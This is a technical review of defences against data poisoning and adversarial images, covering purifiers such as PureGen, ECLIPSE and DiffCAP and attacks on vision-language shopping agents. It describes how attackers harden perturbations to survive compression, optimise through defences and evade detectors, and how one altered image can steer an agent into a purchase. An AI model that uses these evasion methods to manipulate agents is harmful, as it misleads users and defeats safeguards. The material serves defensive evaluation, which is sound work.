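A training set can be cleaned once and then used to train many models. In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured how long cleaning takes on CIFAR-10. Training one classifier took 3,690 seconds, and cleaning the data beforehand added 923 seconds with one of their purifiers and 4,181 with the other. Spread over a hundred classifiers, that would add only about 9 or 42 seconds to each.

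The faster purifier is an energy-based model, a network G that gives natural-looking images a low score, called the energy, and odd ones a high score. Poisoned images tend to score higher than clean ones. The purifier repeatedly moves the image a little way towards lower energy and adds some noise ε:

new x = x − s∇G(x) + √(2s) · ε

Here s is the step size and ∇G(x) is the direction in which the energy rises fastest. After about 150 steps, a typical purified image is closer to the clean original than to the poisoned version. The slower purifier is a diffusion model trained on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise steps. It never learns to generate images from pure noise, but it restores lightly noised images better.

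In *PureVQ-GAN*, Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) replaced these repeated steps with a single pass, which they say is more than 50 times faster. Their network divides a CIFAR-10 image into an 8 × 8 grid, matches each cell to the nearest of 512 learned entries in a codebook, and rebuilds the image from those entries. A faint perturbation has little influence on which entry the network picks. The network learns to produce sharp images by training against a second network, which learns to tell rebuilt images from real ones.

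Both teams tested their purifiers against two attacks that leave the labels correct. Narcissus adds a faint trigger to images. Gradient matching uses no trigger and instead perturbs training images so that the trained model misclassifies one specific, unaltered photograph. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on clean test images, then attack success rate, both in per cent.

| Attack and dataset | No defence | JPEG | PureGen, energy | PureGen, diffusion | PureVQ-GAN |
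|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus, CIFAR-10 | 94.9 / 44.0 | 92.9 / 1.8 | 92.9 / 1.4 | 91.0 / 1.6 | 94.6 / 1.6 |
| Gradient matching, CIFAR-10 | 94.8 / 44.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 | 93.0 / 1.0 | 90.9 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 |
| Narcissus, CINIC-10 | 86.3 / 62.1 | 81.1 / 18.9 | 82.4 / 7.7 | 79.4 / 4.8 | not tested |
| Gradient matching, Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 10.0 | 63.3 / 2.0 | 50.5 / 0.0 | not tested |

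On CIFAR-10, plain JPEG compression protects about as well as any of the purifiers, takes almost no computing time and lowers accuracy by 2 to 5 points. The purifiers have a clearer advantage on the other two datasets, but the diffusion model lowers accuracy by almost 15 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is a harder task. Bhat and colleagues trained it on a different collection of photographs, which may explain part of the loss, although the energy-based model was trained on the same photographs and lost only 2 points.

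Small differences in the table mean little. PureVQ-GAN has an accuracy of 94.6% in one CIFAR-10 test and 92.8% in the other, although the two training sets differ in only a small share of their images. Branch and colleagues also report that the rebuilt images typically differ from the originals by less than 3 steps out of 255. That is surprising, because each image is reduced to 64 grid cells with 512 possible entries each, which takes only 72 bytes, compared with 3,072 bytes for the raw pixels. It is hard to see how the network could rebuild the images so closely unless it has memorised its training images.

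All of these attacks used faint perturbations, mostly on 1% of the images or fewer. When Bhat and colleagues used Narcissus to alter 10% of the training set with perturbations of up to 16/255, the attack still succeeded 78% of the time after cleaning with the energy-based model and 69% with the diffusion model.

They also used the energy score as a rough detector and purified only the highest-scoring images. Against Narcissus at 16 steps on 1% of the images, accuracy was 90.5%, compared with about 86% when either purifier treated every image, and the attack success rate was about the same. But they had to search extensively for a good threshold, which would be hard for a defender without known poison to test on.

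### Training sets with no clean images

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, designed a defence for datasets in which an attacker has perturbed every image to make the data useless for training. It has three steps:

1. Obtain a small set of clean images from the same source, make four extra copies of each, and train a diffusion model on them.
2. Add noise to every training image and remove it with the diffusion model.
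3. Turn a random 40% of the images grey, which disrupts poison hidden in the colours, and add a little noise to all of them.

They support the second step with a theorem that adding noise to poisoned and clean images never increases the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their distributions, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The theorem holds for any two distributions, such as pictures of cats and pictures of dogs, so only experiments can determine whether the poison disappears before the useful content does.

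The table shows accuracy on ordinary test images. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023) proposed the JPEG compression defence, along with greyscale conversion, to make such datasets usable with little computation. Adversarial training is a slower alternative that trains the classifier on attacked images.

| Training set | No defence | JPEG | Adversarial training | ECLIPSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every image poisoned (average of nine attacks) | 27.2% | 79.5% | 75.6% | 83.7% |
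| CIFAR-10, no poison (average of five networks) | 93.9% | 85.0% | 88.7% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet, no poison (one network) | 72.1% | 66.2% | 66.8% | 67.0% |

Cleaning the set raises accuracy by more than 50 points if the whole set is poisoned and lowers it by about 5 points if the set is clean. A defender who doesn't know which is true should clean the set if the chance that it is poisoned is above roughly 7%.

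But in this setting the defender can usually tell whether the data is poisoned by training a model on the raw data and testing it on some trusted images. An attack that cuts accuracy to 27% would be hard to miss. ECLIPSE already requires about 2,000 trusted images for CIFAR-10, and labelling a few hundred of them would be enough for this test. The test would take one extra training run, and the defender would clean the set only if the model did badly.

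The check also guards against cleaning a set that is only mildly poisoned. Under one of the nine attacks, the undefended network reached 86.6% accuracy, and ECLIPSE reduced this to 77.2%, a larger drop than the poison had caused.

Wang and colleagues also tested ECLIPSE against an attack designed to defeat it, and accuracy after cleaning was still 82.6%. They optimised the poison against a classifier adapted from the diffusion model's network, without running the full purification process, so a more thorough attack might be more effective.

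### Clean data and raw inputs

The three methods differ in what they need to train the purifier and in what the finished classifier sees.

| Method | Images that train the purifier | Images that the finished classifier receives |
|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | A small clean set from the same source, 1.5% to 4% as large as the training set | Raw |
| PureGen | A separate public collection | Raw |
| PureVQ-GAN | The poisoned training set itself | Purified |

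A small clean set from the same source is hard to obtain if the source is the open web. A public collection is easier to find but may not resemble the images to be cleaned. Bhat and colleagues cleaned CIFAR-10 with purifiers trained on less and less similar images, such as flowers and faces. Protection remained good throughout. Accuracy fell slightly with the energy-based model and considerably more with the diffusion model.

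Training a purifier on poisoned images seems to do limited harm. When Bhat and colleagues poisoned all the purifier's training classes with Narcissus, the defence still worked in most cases. The clearest exception was the energy-based model with perturbations of up to 16 steps, where the attack success rate rose from 9% to 18%.

With ECLIPSE and PureGen, the classifier is trained on purified images but used on raw ones. Raw images contain noise and fine texture that the purifier removed from the training set, so the classifier may be less accurate on them. Some of the measured accuracy loss may come from this mismatch rather than from missing detail. A defender can check by testing the same classifier on both raw and purified images.

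Branch and colleagues avoid the mismatch by purifying the test images too. The defender must then purify every input the deployed model receives, rather than cleaning the dataset once. Purifying test images also makes their Narcissus result harder to interpret, because removing the trigger from those images would make the attack fail even if the classifier had learned the backdoor. Their gradient-matching result is better evidence that cleaning the training set works, because that attack has no trigger to remove.

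### Evidence that cleaning costs little

Other results suggest that a defender can treat every training image without losing accuracy. *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia et al., 2021) makes this claim for augmentation, which means altering images at random during training. Examples include blending two pictures and their labels (mixup) and pasting a piece of one picture into another (CutMix). Developers often do this anyway because it can improve accuracy, and in that case the protection requires no extra processing.

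Augmentation doesn't work against every kind of poison. When Wang and colleagues tried it on datasets in which every image was poisoned, average accuracy was 29.5% with mixup and 35.6% with CutMix, compared with 27.2% for no defence. This is consistent with the results of Borgnia and colleagues, who studied targeted poison and backdoors. Augmentation is a sensible default, but a defender who relies on it alone remains exposed to attacks that poison the whole dataset.

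Cleaning can raise accuracy if the poison was lowering it. In one of Bhat and colleagues' tests, the developer trained only the last layer of an existing network, on a set in which 10% of the images were poisoned. Without cleaning, the attack succeeded 94% of the time and accuracy was 83.6%. After diffusion purification, the attack never succeeded and accuracy rose to 93.8%.

Diffusion can also purify full-sized photographs with little loss of accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested AVATAR, an earlier purifier that leaves out ECLIPSE's greyscale and noise steps, on clean ImageNet pictures. Purification changed accuracy from 72.1% to 72.3% with one network and from 77.8% to 73.1% with another.

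So a large accuracy loss isn't inevitable, but it is much less clear that losses would be as small on the collections developers use today as they were on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10's tiny images fall into ten broad classes, such as trucks and cats, which a classifier can tell apart without fine detail. A vision-language model may need that detail to read a street sign or distinguish two similar churches. OVEN, which tests recognition of specific entities, is closer to that kind of work, and accuracy on it fell by 12 points.

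The attacks have been shown to work on larger datasets than those used to test the defences. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) introduced gradient matching and used it against networks trained from scratch on full-sized ImageNet. The largest dataset on which PureGen was tested against gradient matching is Tiny ImageNet, and for PureVQ-GAN it is CIFAR-10. None of the three purification studies trained a vision-language model on a cleaned web-scale collection, so their results don't show how much purification would reduce such a model's performance on clean data. To measure this, a developer would have to train a smaller model on a cleaned sample and test it on reading text, counting and fine distinctions as well as broad classes.

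### Purification against protective perturbations

When people poison their own pictures to protect them, as artists do with Nightshade, it is the data collector who purifies the images. Results on small images suggest that purification often defeats this protection. Bhat and colleagues tested a perturbation that cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy to 11.5%. Purifying the images with their energy-based model raised accuracy to 85.2%, and JPEG compression alone raised it to 79.2%.

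*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers a scenario in which someone collects a person's photographs from social media, adds captions naming them, and fine-tunes a vision-language model on the results. Anyone who later shows the model another photograph of that person can learn who it is. To prevent this, the owner perturbs each photograph before posting it, by at most 8 steps out of 255, so that the model's internal representation of it points in nearly the opposite direction.

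The collector then purifies the photographs before fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model identified the person. The brief prompts are requests for a description, and the probing prompts are direct questions about the person.

| Photographs used for fine-tuning | Brief prompts | Probing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Protected | 2.1% | 7.2% |
| Protected, then JPEG at quality 75 | 16.5% | 19.3% |
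| Protected, then JPEG at quality 50 | 24.4% | 27.6% |
| Protected, then 100 steps of diffusion purification | 28.2% | 31.4% |
| Protected, then 250 steps of diffusion purification | 22.3% | 26.8% |

With brief prompts, the best purifier recovered only 26 of the 92 percentage points that the protection had removed. Finding a few unprotected photographs would help the collector more. When one in five was unprotected, the model identified the person 51% of the time without any purification.

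Increasing the number of steps from 100 to 250 made identification less frequent, and the same happened in the six other scenarios, which covered possessions and relationships. Miao and colleagues suggest that the stronger setting distorts the content the model relies on. This is plausible because recognising a face depends on fine detail, which a diffusion model replaces with generated detail. Similarly, ECLIPSE's accuracy, averaged over eight attacks, rose from 79.8% to 83.8% when the noise level went from 50 to 100 steps, then fell to 81.6% at 150.

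However, Miao and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on purified unprotected photographs, which would have directly measured how much content purification removes. A defender worried about overly strong purification should include that test. If a model trained on purified clean images does much worse than one trained on the originals, the setting is too strong, regardless of how well it removes the poison.

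### Keeping the originals

A defender should save the purified images as a new copy and keep the originals. Nothing can recover the detail that a purifier replaces, so a defender who overwrites the files can't correct a setting that was too strong or switch to a better purifier later. The originals also contain the evidence that a future detector would need. If a detector for a particular tool's perturbations appears, as LightShed did for Nightshade, the defender can scan the originals, purify the flagged ones and use the rest unchanged.

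In a retrieval database, the original images may be useful straight away. The perturbation in Liu and colleagues' clean-label attack only serves to get the planted pair retrieved, and the false text then misleads the model. The system could search with the purified images and then give the model the originals of whatever it finds. The model would then have the fine detail it needs to answer, although purification might still make the search less accurate. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and their results don't show how much of the 12-point loss came from the search and how much from the model reading purified images.

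Keeping both the original and cleaned images roughly doubles the storage. The defender also has to keep training jobs from reading the poisoned originals by mistake, for example by storing them under separate access rights and recording which purifier and settings produced each cleaned copy.

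## Cleaning every image a vision-language agent sees

A defender who cleans live inputs has to purify each image as it arrives, while a user waits. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* gives the most detailed measurements of this overhead. Lin and colleagues put several purifiers in front of an agent, meaning a vision-language model that acts on the images it receives.

The attackers in these experiments used adversarial examples and didn't alter the model's training data, so the results don't show how well purification removes poison. They do show how much performance is lost by transforming every image, because that loss is measured on unmanipulated images.

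### The tasks and the attackers

The agent runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model. In the first task, it answers a question about the text in a photograph from the TextVQA collection. In the second, it sees a shop page of 960 × 540 pixels with five product photos, each 176 pixels square, and a search box that names a product. It has to pick the named product, and without a defence it does so on 93% of clean pages.

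The attacker has a copy of the model and knows the task. On the photographs, the attacker may change each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255, which is hard to see. On the shop pages, the attacker may change only the photo of one wrong product, but by up to 64 steps per pixel. These larger changes are visible, but two people who checked the altered photos could still tell what the products were.

Lin and colleagues prepared eight attacks for each shop page. Five add slowly varying patterns, called low-frequency perturbations. The other three are "web-hardened", meaning the attacker optimised them to survive the compression, rescaling, noise and blur that an image may undergo on the web. For each defence and page, the researchers counted only the most damaging of the eight. The attacker in these tests doesn't know which defence is in use. A separate test used an attacker who knows the defence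 and optimises the image through it.

The researchers used 250 questions and 200 shop pages to measure how much pre-processing lowers performance on clean images, but only 60 pages to test the shop attacks. They then repeated the main tests on up to 1,000 new questions and 300 new pages.

### The cost of reading text

Divide-and-Conquer (DC) did best among the purifiers. *Divide and Conquer* (2025) criticises ordinary diffusion purification for adding the same noise to every pixel, which damages normal ones. DC instead adds strong noise to the regions the model attends to and weaker noise elsewhere, then removes both. The official version runs the diffusion network 200 times per purification, and Lin and colleagues also built a version that runs it four times.

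The diffusion network accepts only images of 256 × 256 pixels. A defender can shrink the whole image to that size, as DC's own software does, or cut it into overlapping tiles of that size, purify each one and rejoin them. Tiling keeps the image at its native resolution, and a shop page needs about 15 tiles.

Each purification also starts from fresh random noise, so two purified copies of the same photograph differ slightly. Lin and colleagues call each copy a draw. The agent can answer from one draw, or answer from several and take a vote. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the agent lost on the text task with each choice.

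| Purifier | Resolution | Scoring | First questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC, 4 steps | Shrunk to 256 pixels | Vote over 8 draws | 35.7 | 41.5 |
| DC, 4 steps | Native | Average score of 4 draws | 10.8 | not tested |
| DC, 200 steps | Native | Average score of 4 draws | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| DC, 4 steps | Native | Vote over 20 draws | 4.0 | 5.9 |
| SSNI | Native | Vote over 10 draws | 2.8 | 2.1 |
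| DiffCAP | Native | Vote over 8 draws | −0.8 | −0.1 |

Most of the damage comes from shrinking the image. In a photograph 1,024 pixels wide, letters 20 pixels high shrink to 5 pixels, and no purifier can restore the lost detail. The loss is smaller on shop pages because the agent only has to recognise objects. The four-step purifier lowered the score there by 16.5 points after shrinking and by 3.0 points at native resolution.

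The average score of four draws measures how well a single purified copy does, so a defender who purifies each photograph once should expect to lose about 11 points. Voting across copies reduces the loss to 4 points because different copies garble different words. If 7 of 20 copies of a price tag turn an 18 into a 13, the other copies can outvote them.

The vote takes a lot of computation. One four-step draw takes 1.41 seconds on an H100 GPU, so 20 draws take about 28 seconds per photograph, and the model also has to answer the question 20 times. A service that receives a million photographs a day would need about 330 GPUs running around the clock for the purification alone, compared with about 16 for a single draw. Using all 200 steps took 64 seconds per draw and gave no better accuracy.

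Other models may lose more than 4 points. When Lin and colleagues repeated the text task with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an older model from the same family, shrinking the images lowered the score by 58.8 points. That was 32.3 points more than purifying at native resolution, which therefore still lowered the score by about 26 points. SSNI and DiffCAP lowered it by only 2.1 and 0.1 points, so the older model can handle light purification but apparently not DC's heavier noise. Both models lost few points on clean shop pages.

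### Protection at the same clean cost

Lin and colleagues compared the purifier with JPEG compression, added noise and bit-depth reduction. For each of these three, they chose the setting that lowered performance on clean images the most without lowering it more than the purifier did. For JPEG, this was quality 60. The table shows the results on shop pages.

| Defence | Clean cost, points | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker |
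|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 7.5 | 68.3% | not tested |
| Added noise | 3.4 | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| DC, 4 steps | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC, 4 steps, more noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |
| Same noise level everywhere (0.2) | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| SSNI | 2.5 | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| DiffCAP | 1.0 | 30.0% | 10.0% |

(The informed attacks on SSNI and DiffCAP used only 20 pages. On those pages, the unaware attacker left SSNI with 45.0% accuracy and DiffCAP with 25.0%.)

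With 60 attacked pages, a difference of two or three points between rows is too small to be meaningful. The gap between JPEG at quality 60 and the four-step purifier is much too large to be chance, and it reappeared on 273 new pages, with 44.0% for JPEG and 83.2% for the purifier. On the older model, the purifier kept 78.3% accuracy against the web-hardened attacks, while the best simple transformation that reduced clean accuracy by a similar amount kept 28.3%.

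The choice of attack matters a great deal in such comparisons, because testing only a weaker attack can make JPEG compression look sufficient. Lin and colleagues took their shop task from *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration* (2026), whose attack draws the model's attention to one product. They report that in that paper's tests, JPEG at quality 75 cut the attack's success rate on a Qwen3-VL model from 93.3% to 21.6%. When they ran the same attack on their own pages with a limit of 8 steps, JPEG and blur kept accuracy at 95% or higher. Accuracy with the same transformations was only about 30% against the web-hardened attacks, which had a higher limit and were designed to withstand compression.

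Faint perturbations of the photographs gave a similar result. The attackers first optimised their images to survive JPEG at qualities from 60 to 95, and compression at quality 20 kept accuracy at 66.9%. Adding one attack optimised to survive qualities down to 10 lowered this to 57.1%. That attacker only had to prepare for a wider range and did not need to know the defender's setting. Against the same attacks, the four-step purifier kept accuracy at 87.6%, SSNI at 84.7% and DiffCAP at 60.6%, compared with 22.8% for no defence.

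The informed attacker lowered the accuracy of every defence in the table. Part of the fall may come from extra searching rather than knowledge of the defence, because this attacker starts from the best existing attack and searches for another 60 rounds. The four-step purifier's 57.5% is also an upper bound. Calculating a gradient through several passes of a diffusion network, with new noise each time, is difficult, so a better search might find images that do more harm. In a check on 20 pages, a search three times as long with a fresh restart lowered accuracy by another 2.5 points for DC and 15 points for the uniform noise level. The researchers did not report this check for the version with more noise, so its 80.8% is less certain. Still, that result suggests that heavier noise helps most against an informed attacker.

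These results allow a rough break-even calculation. Without a defence, the unaware attacker made the agent pick the planted product on 43 of the 60 pages, so accuracy was at most 28%. The four-step purifier therefore saves at least 59 correct choices per 100 attacked pages and loses 3 per 100 clean pages. JPEG also loses 3 but may save as few as 12. The table gives the attack prevalence above which each defence would be worthwhile, assuming these minimum gains and ignoring computing time.

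| Damage from one forced choice | DC, 4 steps | JPEG, quality 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Same as one ordinary mistake | 5% | 20% |
| 100 times one ordinary mistake | 1 page in 2,000 | 1 page in 400 |

Computing time matters more when attacks are rare. The agent uses four draws per shop page, and each draw takes 1.05 seconds. If one page in 2,000 is under attack, the defender uses about 2.3 GPU-hours for each attacked page, whereas JPEG takes almost no computing time.

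### A purifier that costs little and protects little

DiffCAP appears to solve the problem of clean cost, since its effect on text reading was too small to measure. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models*, designed it to add only as much noise as each image needs. It works in four steps:

1. Compute the image's embedding, the list of numbers with which an image encoder summarises its content.
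2. Add a little noise and compute the embedding again.
3. If the two embeddings are still clearly different, add more noise and compare again.
4. Once an extra dose of noise barely changes the embedding, stop and let a diffusion model remove all the noise.

The defence relies on adversarial perturbations being fragile. Noise disrupts the perturbation and changes the image's embedding. Once the embedding settles, the perturbation should have lost its effect. Fu and colleagues set the stopping threshold using 100 pairs of clean and attacked images.

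In its developers' tests, DiffCAP protected well against attacks but noticeably reduced accuracy on clean images. It lowered the accuracy of the model LLaVA on clean TextVQA images from 37.1% to 28.3%, a loss of almost a quarter of its correct answers. DiffPure lowered it to 20.9%, and a trainable form of JPEG to 34.6%. Under an attack that changed pixels by up to 4 steps, accuracy was 0% without a defence, 28.9% with DiffCAP and 21.1% with the trainable JPEG.

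Lin and colleagues found the opposite on shop pages, where DiffCAP lowered clean accuracy by 1 point but left accuracy under attack at only 30.0%, about the same as no defence. Unlike a fragile perturbation, a visible, smooth one lets the embedding settle early, so DiffCAP stops after adding little noise, and both the product photo and the attack survive. Lin and colleagues tried five variants with different encoders and thresholds, including one that used the agent's own image encoder, and the best kept 35.0% accuracy. Their text results also fit this explanation, since DiffCAP protected much better against faint perturbations.

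Fu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about DiffCAP, and accuracy hardly fell. On TextVQA with LLaVA and a limit of 8 steps, accuracy was 22.7% against an attacker who ignored DiffCAP, 24.3% against one who approximated a gradient through it, and 21.7% against one who also averaged over the random noise. Knowing more about a defence shouldn't make an attacker less successful, so the 24.3% suggests that the attacker's search was weak. DiffCAP does little harm on clean shop pages, but it would give a defender almost no protection.

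### Estimating where and how strongly to purify

DC and SSNI both try to limit the damage to clean content by analysing the image before purifying it. DC estimates where to purify from the regions that the model attends to, while SSNI estimates how strongly to purify. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains that SSNI uses what the diffusion model has learned about natural images to measure how far an image deviates from clean data, then adds more noise to images that deviate more. If this worked, clean images would receive light treatment and attacked images heavy treatment, without anyone labelling them.

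To test this, Lin and colleagues removed the estimates and kept the rest. Without its mask, DC had almost the same clean accuracy, 90.25% compared with 90.0% with the mask. Accuracy under attack was 84.2% instead of 87.5%, a difference that could be due to chance, and on the new pages the gap was 1.6 points. Applying the strong noise to the whole page lowered clean accuracy by another 8.5 points and gave no extra protection.

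The result for noise strength was clearer. A fixed noise level of 0.175, on a scale where 1 is pure noise, matched SSNI's clean accuracy of 90.5%. Under attack, accuracy was 75.0% with the fixed level and 56.7% with SSNI. On the new pages, the gap was 17.9 points.

SSNI failed because it barely distinguished the attacked photos from clean ones. Its average level for the product photo under attack was 0.0785 when the photo was clean, and a low-frequency perturbation raised this by only 0.0008, or about 1%. The perturbation resembles a soft shadow or a change of lighting, both common in natural photographs. Lin and colleagues measured this only for the low-frequency attacks, but the web-hardened attacks on their own also brought SSNI down to 56.7%, so its estimator probably underestimates those too.

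A noise-level estimator has to tell clean images from attacked ones to treat clean images gently and attacked images harshly, so an attacker who makes the image look natural defeats it just as they would a detector. The evidence covers only one estimator and one kind of mask, so a better estimator might still work. SSNI's estimates also helped somewhat. They averaged 0.048 on the attacked pages, and applying that level to every image kept only 33.3% accuracy under attack, well below SSNI's 56.7%, though it lost one point less accuracy on clean images.

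Lin and colleagues also tested SSNI on attacked photos that they had halved in size, compressed at JPEG quality 75 and enlarged again, as a website might do with an upload. SSNI kept 88.3% accuracy, close to the four-step purifier's 90.8%. A marketplace that re-encodes all its sellers' photos might manage with lighter purification, but an agent that browses arbitrary sites can't count on them to re-encode their images.

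### Why sparing the rest of the page saves nothing

The shop page contains five photos, along with a header, prices, ratings and plain background. Only one photo contains the attack, but Lin and colleagues found that purifying that photo alone saved no accuracy compared with purifying the whole page.

Blanking out the photo of the requested product cut the agent's accuracy to 21%, about what guessing among five products would give. Blanking out one of the other photos left it at 93.5%. The agent therefore chooses by recognising the right photo, not by eliminating the others.

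The attack has to act on the text in the image. On the photographs, an attacker who could alter only the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of 50 images, compared with 5% of 21 images for an attacker who could alter an equal area away from the text. The first attacker searched for longer, but when both searched equally long, the gap on the 21 shared images was still 38 percentage points.

The accuracy loss on clean images also comes mainly from purifying the product photos or, on the text task, the tiles with text. Purifying only the photos lowered accuracy 1.05 times as much as purifying the whole page, a difference within the margin of error. Purifying everything except the photos lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which may also be zero. On the text task, purifying only the tiles with text lowered accuracy 1.13 times as much as purifying all of them, and purifying the other tiles caused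 no measurable loss.

Purifying the background therefore does no harm, and skipping it wouldn't help the agent answer correctly. The agent's answer depends on a few pixels, which the attacker has to change and the purifier has to alter to undo the attack. Skipping the background could still save computing time, since the five photos cover about 30% of the page and a shop's software can locate them without having to detect anything.

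How much cleaning damages a clean image's usefulness depends on the task. Summarising a whole page requires most of its content, so the damage would be spread more widely. When the answer depends on one element, a defender should measure the damage to that element, because an average over the whole image, such as the typical change per pixel, can be negligible even when the one word that matters has become unreadable.

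### From one decision to a whole task

Each test by Lin and colleagues ends after a single decision, whereas a real agent searches, clicks, reads and pays. Suppose purifying clean images makes an extra 3% of decisions go wrong and a task takes ten decisions. If the errors are independent and the agent never recovers, about 26% of tasks that would have succeeded now fail. Agents do sometimes notice and correct a mistake, so the figure is probably lower, but a small loss of accuracy per image can still make many more tasks fail.

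Attacks don't need to build up in this way. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) tested agents on shopping, booking and similar tasks on 13 public websites. The agents visited the real sites, and the researchers replaced one image with an attacked version inside the agent's browser. The attack got one agent to select its item 90.0% of the time, and that single choice usually led to a completed purchase or booking (86.9% of all tasks).

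The same study tested simple transformations applied to every product image on a page. The attacker could change pixels by up to 16 steps and did not prepare for the defence.

| Transformation | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.9% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 89.3% | 75.2% |
| Slight blur | 100% | 82.5% |
| Noise of up to 8 steps | 90.2% | 81.4% |
| Noise of up to 16 steps | 58.5% | 45.7% |

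The strong noise is a poor trade-off. It loses 41.5 correct choices per 100 clean pages and prevents 46.2 forced ones per 100 attacked pages. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, almost half of the pages would have to be under attack before it did more good than harm. JPEG at quality 75 lowered accuracy by 10.7 points here, compared with 4.0 points in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Part of the difference is probably because the researchers kept only tasks that the agent had solved without a defence, which is why the first row shows 100%. In such a sample, a transformation can only turn right answers into wrong ones, whereas in an ordinary sample it can also turn some wrong answers into right ones, which offsets part of the loss.

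### Documents, medical scans and driving

Documents are probably the hardest case for a generative purifier. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*, tested nine vision-language models on more than a million compressed images. Some of the compression methods are generative. They store a rough description of the picture and redraw the detail, much as a diffusion purifier does. The table shows the average loss for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three methods. The text benchmark, OCRBench, has a maximum score of 1,000.

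| Compression method | Loss on general questions, out of 100 | Loss on reading text, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 13.3 | 335 |
| ELIC, a neural network without redrawing | 5.0 | 87 |
| StableCodec, a diffusion model | 4.8 | 662 |

The diffusion model did the least harm of the three on general questions but by far the most on text, because it can replace letters with plausible but wrong ones. The settings were much harsher than a defender would normally choose, with JPEG quality between 1 and 6. The generative methods generally produced even smaller files than JPEG, which accounts for some of the damage. The figures therefore don't predict how much a purifier would reduce performance on clean images, but they do show that a test on general questions can miss most of the harm to text.

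Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models didn't consistently lose less performance on compressed images. They attribute part of the loss to information that compression destroyed, which no model can recover, and the rest to unfamiliar distortions that a model could learn to handle. A small add-on network that they trained on compressed images improved performance by 10% to 30%. A defender who purifies every input could similarly train the model on purified images to recover some of the performance lost on clean images.

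There is less evidence on how much these defences reduce performance on clean medical images. *Secure yet fragile* examines CLIP models, which match images with text, after fine-tuning on medical images. It uses defences that act while the model is in use, because they avoid resource-intensive retraining. One of these, CLIPure, corrects the image's embedding rather than its pixels. When Fu and colleagues tested CLIPure on captioning everyday photographs, LLaVA's score on clean images fell only from 115.5 to 115.1. Under a faint attack, however, it scored 4.9 with CLIPure and 4.0 with no defence. The researchers suggest that CLIPure corrects a summary of the image that the captioning model barely uses. A defence that protects a scan classifier might therefore do nothing for a model that writes reports about scans.

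A pixel purifier that uses a diffusion model trained on everyday photographs could replace a small lesion in a medical scan with plausible healthy tissue, and a doctor who saw only the purified copy would have no reason to doubt it. A hospital would need to measure how much accuracy purification loses on unpoisoned scans with small findings, since average accuracy over all scans could hide the loss.

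Purification may be too slow for driving, regardless of its accuracy. *DBLP* (2025), which proposes a faster purifier, notes that slow purification restricts use in applications such as autonomous driving. *Fighting Fire with Fire (F3)* (2025) reports that DiffPure takes nearly 50 times as long to run as a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters takes to produce its answer. Newer purifiers are faster, but DiffCAP still takes about 1.1 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 15 metres. The car would travel 58 metres during the four draws that Lin and colleagues used for each shop page.

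## Ways to avoid transforming every image equally

A defender can avoid both transforming every image equally and remaining exposed to poisoning by finding the images that need treatment, making the treatment less harmful, or removing the weakness the attacker exploits.

### Sending only flagged images to the purifier

Routing transforms live inputs selectively. By the formulas given earlier, it can work better than transforming every image equally, even with an imperfect detector, provided that attackers can't easily evade the detector.

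*Adversarial Purification with Score-based Generative Models* (Yoon, Hwang and Lee, 2021) uses one network for both detection and purification. For any image, the network gives a "score", a list of pixel changes that would make the image look more natural. The purifier adds random noise and then repeatedly applies these changes. The detector measures the overall size of the score before any purification, because a clean photograph should need little correction. Images whose score is larger than a threshold get noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the others get 0.05.

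The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8 steps out of 255. The attacker knew about the purifier and approximated a gradient through it, but did not try to fool the detector.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.8% | 0.0% |
| Strong noise for every image | 86.1% | 70.0% |
| Weak noise for every image | 93.4% | 6.1% |
| Detector chooses the noise | 95.7% | 69.9% |

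Routing recovered almost all of the 9.7 points of clean accuracy lost to strong noise. The 95.7% is a little puzzling, since clean images that receive weak noise should score about 93.4%. Yoon and colleagues write that the detector prevents unnecessary purification, so the version they tested may have left unflagged images unpurified. That would also save computing time, because the detector needs one pass through the network and the purifier needs many.

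They also devised a "joint" attack, which changes the image both to mislead the classifier and to shrink the score. Against the purifier without a detector, it was about as strong as the ordinary attack, leaving 70.6% accuracy. They found that attacked images usually have larger scores than clean ones, except under joint attacks. But they don't report testing the joint attack on the version with the detector, which is the most important test for routing. An attacked image that passes as clean receives weak noise at most, which the table shows gives little protection.

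Routing also works less well on harmless but unusual photographs. Yoon and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 images with simulated fog, and the undefended classifier got 87.9% of them right. Strong purification lowered this to 63.0%, and routing raised it only to 76.5%. On low-contrast images the three figures were 75.2%, 48.0% and 53.1%. The detector probably flagged many of these images as attacks, so a defender whose cameras work in bad weather would benefit much less from routing than the results on clear photographs suggest.

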